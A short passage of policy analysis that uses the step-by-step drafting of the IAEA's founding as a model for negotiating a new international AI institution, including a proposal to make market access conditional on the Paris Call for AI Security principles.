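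The IAEA's founders avoided both problems for a while by widening the group in steps. Eight countries wrote a draft specific enough to argue about, and an expanded group of twelve then negotiated the most difficult clauses before 82 delegations saw them. The Soviet Union agreed to join the negotiations about a year after Washington had decided to go ahead without it. The State Department wasn't certain why Moscow had changed its mind, but the existence of a draft must have made staying out less attractive.

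The leaders who called for a new AI institution in September 2026 could likewise write a draft first and invite Washington and Beijing later. They would start from a weaker position than the United States did in 1954 because they don't control the leading models, but they do control access to large markets. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested making market access conditional on the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. If the EU adopted that condition, developers would have a reason to want their home governments to join the negotiations while others were still drafting the rules.
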